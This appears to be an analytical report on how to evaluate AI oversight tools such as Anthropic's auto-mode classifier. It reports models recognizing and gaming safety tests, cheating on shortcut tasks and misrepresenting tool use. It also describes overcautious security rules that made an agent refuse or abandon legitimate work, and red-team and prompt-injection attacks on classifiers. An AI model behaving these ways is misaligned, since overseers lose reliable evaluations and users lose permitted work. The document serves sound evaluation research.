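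Very rare events are the hardest for planted tests to imitate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very bad at spotting the rarest items. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a company plants one in 100, its test is two tenfold drops away from real conditions.

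Planted cases can also change how people treat the real ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an experiment in which 290 people labeled images of blood cells in online contests. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on those. The rest stood in for unlabeled work, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues randomly assigned the contest site's users to groups that saw different shares of cancerous cells among the known images.

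When that share was also 20%, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabeled images. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, although the unlabeled images were equally likely to be cancerous in both groups. A company that plants many tests and gives feedback is therefore training its reviewers as well as measuring them. The resulting miss rate may be accurate while the tests continue, but it won't apply after they stop. The effect of the training may also persist for a while. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners stayed more alert for a while after a run of bags with many banned objects.

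Airports use this effect on purpose. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real bags, which makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback. Under European rules, airports also use the results to decide who needs more training. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the planted threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but an airport that knew only its own 88% could easily be overconfident.

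Part of that 88% may come from recognizing the test. Screeners at the airport judged that 34% of a sample of the planted images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Someone who learns to spot badly inserted pictures will score well without getting better at finding weapons, like the employee who filters out simulated phishing by its hidden marker. Users could recognize a planted command the same way if it has nothing to do with their task.

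Companies can avoid much of this by adapting planted commands from real incidents to fit the work in progress, and by planting very few per person across many people. Anthropic's single command per tester was a good choice in that respect. Evans and colleagues planted as many normal mammograms as cancerous ones, and a test of permission prompts could likewise include harmless commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes a folder of temporary files. If reviewers refused harmful and harmless commands equally often, they would not be telling them apart.

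## Evaluations paid for by the seller

Anthropic paid for its study of 1,053 testers, and it sells the product that did better. KnowBe4's benchmark and 1Password's SCAM test also come from companies with something to sell. Such an interest can affect a result without anyone falsifying data, because whoever pays for a study usually has a say in what it compares, which cases it includes, what it counts, when it stops and whether it is published.

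### How an honest study can favor its sponsor

A company that sells a checker for AI agents can choose tests that make it look more effective. It can compare the checker with having no safeguard at all rather than with a short list of forbidden commands, test it on obvious data theft rather than ambiguous requests, and count blocked commands rather than damage. These choices all have respectable reasons behind them, since data theft is serious and blocks are easy to count. An employee who believes in the product could make the favorable choice every time without noticing.

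Sellers are also more likely to get a false positive if they decide when to stop collecting data by looking at the results. If a tool does nothing, a single analysis at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant difference. If the seller checks the data at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the chance rises to about 14%.

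The seller may also choose which results to publish. Suppose five outside teams each test the checker on 20 dangerous actions, and its true catch rate is 80%. There is a 68% chance that at least one team will find a catch rate of 90% or more. If the seller publishes only that team's report, every number in it will be accurate, but readers will think the checker is better than it is.

### What happened in medicine

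The best measurements of sponsorship bias come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The table gives the main results as risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that something was more common in the company-sponsored studies.

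| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of the studies without company sponsorship had favorable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low in quality.

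By the usual standards, the company-sponsored studies looked at least as sound as the others. They more often had satisfactory blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment), and the reviewers found no difference in how well they randomized patients or followed them up. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that standard checks can't explain. One of them, Lisa Bero, said that researchers had no validated way to detect this bias and that few journals required a description of the sponsor's role (University of Sydney, 2017).

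Sponsored studies may also get more favorable results because companies choose which products to test and may fund the ones most likely to work. This could happen even if sponsors never influenced a study. Selection less easily explains why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, because a promising drug should make both more favorable. But that finding is based on only six papers, and the upper end of its confidence interval is close to 1.

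Even if the whole difference is bias, a favorable sponsored study is still some evidence that a product works. Suppose that half of all products work, and that independent studies favor 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A favorable independent study then raises the chance that a product works from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that sponsored studies favor 80% of the products that work and 47% of those that don't, which makes favorable results 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies as in independent ones. A favorable sponsored study then raises the chance to only 63%. Apart from the ratio of 1.27, these rates are invented. Nobody has measured the equivalent ratio for AI oversight.

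### Vendors in phishing research

Vendors' involvement in phishing research varies widely. KnowBe4 analyzes its own customers' data and publishes the results as a benchmark. The benchmark's main weakness is that it has no control group, which would be a problem even if a university had published the same analysis.

At UC San Diego Health, the vendor Proofpoint supplied the simulation platform and the original lessons, but the employer randomly assigned its staff and the researchers analyzed the data. Under the contract with Proofpoint, Ho and colleagues could not publish specific phishing messages or training material from its platform, but they could describe each lure and report its failure rate. The result they published was bad for sellers of training.

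The restriction has made the result harder to interpret. Defenders of training say the trial tested a bad program, and outsiders can't read the lessons to check. Another employer also can't repeat the trial with the same materials. A vendor can therefore weaken a study by keeping its product confidential, even if it doesn't influence the results.

The vendor in Rozema and Davis's trial had an even larger role, supplying the courses, the library of phishing emails and the software that recorded clicks and reports. The trial still found no significant benefit from training. The firm's own security staff rated the difficulty of the emails, and its training system assigned employees to groups at random. If the vendor's software had miscounted clicks, it would probably have done so about equally in all three groups, with little effect on the comparison.

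Rozema and Davis don't name the vendor, so readers can't check the training itself. They also overstated their null result, which sponsorship can't explain because a null result was not in the vendor's interest. Researchers who try to reproduce a finding have their own reasons to want a clear answer.

The vendor's involvement in these studies is a reason to look closely at who controlled the assignment, the measurements and the publication, but it doesn't show that a result is wrong.

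### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week test of auto mode before making it the default. Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode's classifier blocked them. The cases included data theft, threats to safety and many other kinds of failure.

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

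The second set is the best feature of this design, but the fall from 12% to 7% combines the two sets, so it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the unseen attacks, but it can be estimated. If the classifier also missed 12% of the unseen attacks at first, catching half of the ones it had missed would leave 6%. Missing 2% of the other 88% would add 1.8 points, for a total of about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, at least those by the same team.

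The classifier may have become better at distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones, or it may just flag more actions of both kinds. Readers can't tell which, because Anthropic doesn't report the false-alarm rate before and after the changes. It also doesn't say how many attacks there were. It does warn readers not to treat the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

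Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the same project but gives no miss rates. It does raise the question of when the classifier should step in, which affects how a miss rate is calculated. Suppose an agent writes a dangerous change into a program and tries to publish it an hour later. If the classifier allows the first step and blocks the second, one scorer could count a miss and another a success. The choice of scoring rule could change the miss rate a lot, even with the same classifier.

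Neither company says whether Anthropic paid for the work or what Apollo was free to publish. Readers should also know that Apollo has two conflicting interests, though neither makes the figures wrong. It invites other developers to commission similar tests, which gives it a reason to please the developers it works with. It also sells its own oversight product, Watcher, which gives it a reason to find fault with other companies' safeguards.

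### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times on each setup, for 720 attempts per setup. It counted an attack as successful if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or enabling fraud.

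The test compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a similar automated checker called Auto-review.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models with no added safeguards (average) | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |

In the heading above these results, Anthropic credits auto mode with reducing the risk of prompt injection. The results are strong evidence that these Claude models resisted these particular attacks, but very weak evidence about auto mode. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it represents 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost no room to improve. The test's clearest evidence that an oversight tool works is for OpenAI's Auto-review, which reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6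 Sol from 137 to 42, or by 69%.

The comparison between the companies is also less clear than it looks from the gap between 0% and 5.83%. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, which it had built itself. This made the conditions more equal but left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Those protections couldn't have improved Claude's score of zero, but OpenAI's might have stopped some of the 42 attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the test mainly measures the underlying models and not every safeguard a customer would have.

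The models also ran at different settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. Anthropic says it wanted to test its competitor's model at the highest reasoning level, but nobody can tell from these results whether more reasoning helps or hurts.

The test used the versions available on July 17, 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results on August 7, and Anthropic says in a footnote that the new version could change the results. The disclosure is useful, but buyers in August were still reading about the older version.

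The choice of attacks could have favored either side. Their creators had refined them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against any model in the published results. Attacks that work on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on an OpenAI model, which would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that had worked on Opus 4.7. A fairer test would refine a separate set of attacks against each product, as a real attacker would.

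Zero successes in 720 attempts don't show that there is no risk, especially when the attempts cover only 72 scenarios. Later in August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed an outside researcher's successful attacks on Claude Code in auto mode. In a few runs, the agent noticed the attack and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the agent's attempt. Counting successful attacks on a fixed set of scenarios can't measure harm that the safeguard causes.

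### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator is most useful when it can see what the company sees and publish what it finds. Until recently, evaluators often could do neither. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR said so at the top of the report, so readers at least knew that OpenAI could have blocked it or asked for changes.

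Both companies have since offered more. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms. Those it gives for Apollo may not apply to the other three organizations.

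| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | What each agreed assessment needs, such as models, source code and monitoring records |
| Control over publication | No veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable (Apollo) |
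| What evaluators may say about removals | Whether there were any, and whether important findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions (Apollo) |

A seller's right to remove information from an evaluation can matter as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

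OpenAI's terms also restrict what evaluators can publish from conversations with its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake published as fact, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that may exist only in what employees say, such as an account of why it ignored an alert.

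Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. Several AI safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

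Giving evaluators access doesn't solve the problem of who pays them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

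Most of these projects examine the risks of AI models, not whether a particular oversight tool reduces harm. The closest is a further test of OpenAI's monitors, which METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to carry out. Evaluators with enough access could also answer questions that published figures leave open. For example, they could report, without publishing any customer's data, whether harm per Claude Code session was lower in auto mode.

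### What a reader should ask for

Some of the most useful disclosures can be made in a single sentence. The table shows which of these Anthropic and Apollo provided for the two outside tests of auto mode.

| Disclosure | Apollo Research | Trajectory Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Had the seller seen the test cases? | One set of two | No |
| How many cases were there? | Not stated | 72, each run ten times |
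| Which versions and settings did the evaluator test? | Not stated | Stated |
| How often did the safeguard block harmless actions? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who commissioned the test? | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Could the evaluator publish without the seller's approval? | Not stated | Not stated |

A seller should also say how many other evaluations it commissioned and what happened to them. Readers will give a favorable report more weight if they know it was the only one commissioned than if it was one of five. If the seller changed its product after a bad result, it should say how many times it changed and retested the product, since a company that keeps retesting will eventually get a good result partly by luck. The evaluator should disclose any other business it has with the seller and any competing product of its own.

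The evaluator and the seller should agree on the main outcome and the comparison before the test begins, and publish that plan with the results. Readers could then see whether the headline figure is the one the evaluator and seller had planned to report. If a contract keeps the test materials secret, the evaluator should disclose this in the report and describe the materials in enough detail for someone else to build a similar test.

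Finally, a report should say whether the company removed anything that mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies removed additional information important to the report's conclusions.

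## How AI agents differ from employees as subjects of study

In some ways an AI agent is an easier subject for an experiment than an employee. A researcher can run it from the same starting point with and without a safeguard, record everything it does and make sure it receives its instructions. But developers replace models within months, copies of a model make the same mistakes, and a model may detect that it is being tested. These differences affect how much of the phishing research applies to each kind of AI oversight.

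### The same agent with and without the tool

In the UC San Diego Health trial, no employee could be in both the trained group and the control group, so each group needed thousands of people for individual differences to average out. With an agent, a researcher can save the conversation, files and permissions just before a risky step, then continue from that point both with a checker and without one. The two runs can then differ only because of the checker or because models choose their words partly at random, so the researcher has to repeat both runs many times. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) used 2,160 runs of each task to separate differences between agent configurations from this random variation.

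OpenAI uses a similar method to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept the beginning of a conversation and had a different model write the next reply. Their predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, which would mean predicting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 10. They compared different models, but the same method could compare one model with and without security instructions.

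Replaying a situation works only if the surroundings are realistic. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, not to changes in what users asked for.

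This problem is worse for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on changing files and websites. Repeating those calls on live systems could also do damage. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore uses a second AI model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated ones for real only 11.6% of the time. After the second model got a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to other sources, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was only guessing.

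Agents also leave better records than employees do. UC San Diego Health couldn't count reports of phishing, but a company can log every command its agents run. The company can then check whether a blocked agent reached the same result another way. The log still won't show some things that matter, such as what the user really wanted or how much a deleted file was worth.

Finally, a company can put its security instructions into every agent session, whereas employees often closed the training page at once. An agent can still fail to follow those instructions. Meller reports that in 1Password's SCAM test, six of the eight models given the security text always refused to forward the meeting notes that contained passwords, but GPT-4.1 Mini failed in one of three runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in all three.

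### Results that expire

The UC San Diego trial tested employees over eight months, and its results probably still describe the hospital's staff fairly well. A trial of that length on an AI agent could outlast several models. OpenAI deployed four versions in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. When Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% miss rate, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5, which it describes as better on most measures of alignment and slightly worse on a few. If the classifier moved to Sonnet 5, it would need a new test, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at judging what a user has allowed.

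A new agent can change the result even if the checker stays the same. If the new agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, the dangerous actions that remain will be harder to recognize, and the checker's miss rate may rise while total harm falls.

Old results keep some of their value, however. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior and found that the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Assuming that every rate would stay the same gave predictions about as good overall as replaying conversations with the new model. An old result is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a company can't tell in advance whether the rate it cares about will change much.

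A company can keep its test of an oversight intervention and repeat it for each new version of an agent. Repeating the test may take days, while repeating the UC San Diego phishing-training trial would take most of another year.

### Copies that fail together

If 1,000 employees each have an independent 10% chance of falling for a lure, the lure will almost always fool between about 70 and 130 of them. Copies of one model with the same instructions do not fail independently. In the extreme case, a 10% failure rate could mean that one lure in ten fools all 1,000 copies and the other nine fool none. A company that tested its agents with a single lure would then have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, however many copies it ran.

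An AI agent can get different results when it repeats the same task, and how much they vary depends on the agent and the task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and the use of tools. For GPT-5 on the two easier levels, about three quarters of the variation in results came from differences between questions, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same question. For the older GPT-4o on the hardest level, 70% came from differences between runs. Rerunning a task is therefore most informative when the agent is inconsistent. For a fixed budget, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend testing more tasks with fewer runs of each.

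Shared failures matter outside the test too. The most effective lure at UC San Diego Health fooled about 31% of the people who received it, so more than two thirds were left who might have warned the others. But an injection that works on one agent may work on nearly every agent with the same setup. A company can also correct all of those agents at once, which it can't do with its staff.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes are correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which twelve models wrote code for 224 problems. Different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o,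 Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some of this agreement may only mean that certain problems are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are hard to recognize, and two checkers each miss 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. Even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, 41% of the actions will get past both checkers, while multiplying their miss rates would give only 25%.

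The reason for the overlap makes little difference to a company that wants a second checker. In this example, the second checker catches only 18% of what the first one missed. The question is relevant to auto mode, where one Claude model checks another's actions. Researchers could measure the overlap by having checkers from several developers judge the same dangerous actions and counting the actions that every checker misses.

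### Models that recognize a test

Employees sometimes recognize simulated phishing, and AI models are often good at recognizing tests. The usual measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used newer transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89 across twelve models. The two studies used different transcripts, so they don't show a trend, but the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families that Li and colleagues tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to near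 the level of US models within a few months.

These scores show what models can do when a researcher asks them directly. To find out whether models notice a test without being asked, researchers often look for remarks about testing in the models' written reasoning. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite.

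If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal activity that distinguished tests from real conversations in all six open models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of this awareness. Anthropic also looks at internal activity. It reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

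Researchers can measure the effect by adding a line about the test to the prompt. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this with agents that come across warnings and restrictions during long tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) used questions on which models' own values can bias their answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts the model to cheat.

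| Task | Line added to the prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks with warnings or restrictions | The agent is in an evaluation | No significant change |
| Long tasks with warnings or restrictions | The test's purpose, stated correctly or incorrectly | Large changes in opposite directions |
| Questions that can reveal bias | The prompt is a test of behavior | Much less bias in almost all models |
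| Task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.1 | The task is part of a benchmark of agent behavior | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 | The task is part of a benchmark of agent behavior | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |

The last two rows also show how quickly a result can become outdated. According to peralice, an earlier post about what models couldn't yet do was out of date within four days. The new result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task.

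Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, whereas people usually worry that models behave better in tests. The gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what the test was about. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work. Other researchers have found little effect in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Opus 4.8. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often, according to Heidari and colleagues.

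A model that recognizes when it is being tested can bias a comparison, even when the researcher runs the same model with and without a safeguard. If the model behaves unusually well whenever it notices a test, the safeguard has little harm to prevent and will look less useful than it is. Security instructions could look more useful than they are, because they hint at what the test measures. Some of the improvement in SCAM might have come from such a hint, which would help less in ordinary work.

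Building tests from real conversations largely keeps models from recognizing them as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic, but almost all of the traditional tests.

Attackers and agents may also adapt to a safeguard. An attacker can often buy the safeguard and practice against it in private, while a phisher who practices on a company's staff risks being reported to the security team. Agents could adapt without anyone intending it if a developer rewards them for finishing tasks during training while a checker is running. A checker's miss rate may therefore be higher a few months after release than it was when measured beforehand.

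### Which lessons carry over

Phishing research applies most directly to training the people who supervise agents. Like the employees in the phishing trials, they are busy, seldom meet real danger and can close a lesson without reading it. A company that wants to teach developers to read permission prompts should expect a small effect that fades within weeks, unless a trial on its own staff shows otherwise. It should also compare the course with a short notice shown whenever a developer approves a planted command. The phishing results are still only a rough forecast, because a developer may judge dozens of prompts a day, while employees at UC San Diego Health got one simulated email a month. Deciding more often could give developers more practice or tire them.

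The methods of phishing-training research also work for testing security instructions given to AI agents, but the size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same. A researcher still needs a comparison without the instructions, legitimate tasks to measure false alarms, and traps that whoever wrote the instructions hasn't seen. The 1.7-point reduction at UC San Diego Health, however, came from a program in which the average employee completed about a quarter of one lesson in eight months. Much of that result reflects how little training people received and how much they may have forgotten between emails, whereas an agent receives the full instructions each time.

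A result from one agent is a poor guide to how another will do. In SCAM, the eight models' safety scores started about 57 points apart and finished within 5 points of each other, so a model's gain depended mostly on how low it scored without the advice. If newer models score higher without the advice, it will help them less. A company also shouldn't expect gains as large as SCAM's in ordinary use, since phishing training looked much better in the laboratory than at work.

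An automated checker resembles an email filter more than a training course. It doesn't have to change anyone's habits, so the reasons phishing training achieved little, such as unread lessons and fading memory, don't apply to it. A company should judge it like a filter, by its miss rate and false-alarm rate. The closest results in the phishing trials come from warnings at the top of suspicious emails, which worked far better than the training page in the same trial. That result doesn't predict a checker's effect either, because a checker makes the decision that a warning leaves to the reader.

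An email filter usually removes a message without the employee seeing it, but an agent carries on after auto mode's checker blocks an action. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around the block. Even a false alarm may lead to only one extra attempt if the agent follows that instruction, but an agent that ignores it may cause the harm the block was meant to prevent a few commands later. Researchers can therefore score an email filter one message at a time, but they have to follow each agent session to its end to measure how much harm a checker prevents.

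## Study designs that would be convincing

Following agent sessions to their end shows how much harm happened with a checker in place, but not how much would have happened without it. The designs in the table differ mainly in how they estimate the harm without the checker. Reruns and planted tests can be done in days but use repeated or invented situations, while the other designs take weeks or months and study ordinary work.

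| Design | What the company assigns | What it measures | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired reruns | The same task, with and without the tool | Harmful actions and finished work in a test environment | Whether the tool changes what this agent does on these tasks |
| Planted tests | Harmless imitations of dangerous actions, at random moments | The share that reviewers or checkers stop | The miss rate for that kind of action |
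| Random assignment | Sessions, developers or teams | Harm and finished work | The effect of adopting the tool |
| Staggered rollout in random order | The date on which each team gets the tool | Harm in teams that have it and teams still waiting | The effect of adopting the tool, if the analysis handles changes over time |
| Random encouragement | An invitation or a default setting | Harm among everyone encouraged and everyone not | The effect on people whose choice the encouragement changed |
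| Recording without enforcing | Nothing, or a random share of blocks to enforce | Actions the checker would have blocked | How often the blocks are right and, with random enforcement, what they prevent |

### Paired reruns

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested security instructions with paired reruns. Dai and Wang turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. Claude Code then attempted 100 other tasks, three times each with the rules and three times without. Every run began with a fresh copy of the same software project.

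With the rules, the share of runs containing an abnormal action fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without the rules. It finished all the legitimate work in 42% of runs, down from 49%. That fall was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ranges from a 17-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the rules may have prevented a good deal of useful work.

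Pairing makes such results easy to read. In 41 of the tasks, something went wrong only without the rules, and in 3 only with them. But every task contained one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The 69.0% therefore doesn't describe ordinary work, and nobody knows how often the rules would interfere with a task that had no such step. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules, because the instructions appeared in the transcript. Three reviewers agreed closely, but they could have shared a bias in favor of the new method.

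The analysis should use the task as its unit rather than the run, because three runs of one task tend to turn out alike. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that treating every run as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting results on new problems. Dai and Wang avoided this by resampling whole tasks.

A study should also score safety separately from whether the agent finished the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 66% of 6,560 runs both completed the task and were unsafe by a measure the researchers had set in advance.

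Reruns can't show how a tool changes people's behavior, such as whether they give the agent riskier work. Reruns are most useful for rejecting weak tools before a company spends months on a field trial.

### Planted tests in real work

A company running planted tests should randomize which sessions get a planted command, when it appears, and whether it is dangerous or a harmless lookalike. Software intercepts the command after the reviewer or checker has decided, so it never runs.

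The company has to remove the planted command from the session's history before work continues, a step that simulated phishing doesn't require. The agent never proposed the command, so a record of it may confuse the agent or affect the checker's later decisions.

A miss rate measured with planted commands applies only to similar actions, and stopping those commands prevents no damage. Regularly planting a few is still a good way to notice that reviewers have become less careful or that an update has made a checker worse.

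### Random assignment of sessions, developers or teams

Random assignment in ordinary work measures every effect of adopting a tool, including carelessness, workarounds and riskier projects. The company has to decide what to assign.

A company that assigns the checker by session has many sessions to work with and can compare each developer with themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that the autonomy they gave agents varied much more between developers than between activities. But a developer who dislikes the setting in one session can close it and open another, or save a risky job for a session with the checker. Developers who get used to the checker may also stop reading permission prompts in sessions without it.

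Assigning developers for the whole trial prevents most of this. But teammates still talk and share code, so the tool may affect people who don't have it. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials* recommends randomizing whole groups when the risk of such contamination is high. This makes the sample much smaller, since a company with 800 developers may have only 80 teams, and one reckless team can noticeably change the result.

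Managers have to keep the original assignment, whatever the unit. If they switch on the checker for developers whose agents have just caused an incident, the group with the checker will end up containing the riskiest users. Phishing records have the same flaw when only people who click get the lesson.

### Staggered rollout in random order

Large companies seldom install a tool everywhere on one day. *The stepped wedge trial design* describes how to learn from a gradual rollout by giving groups the intervention one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. Suppose a company has 40 teams and gives a checker to eight more at the start of each month from February to June. In March, 16 teams have the checker and the other 24 are the control group.

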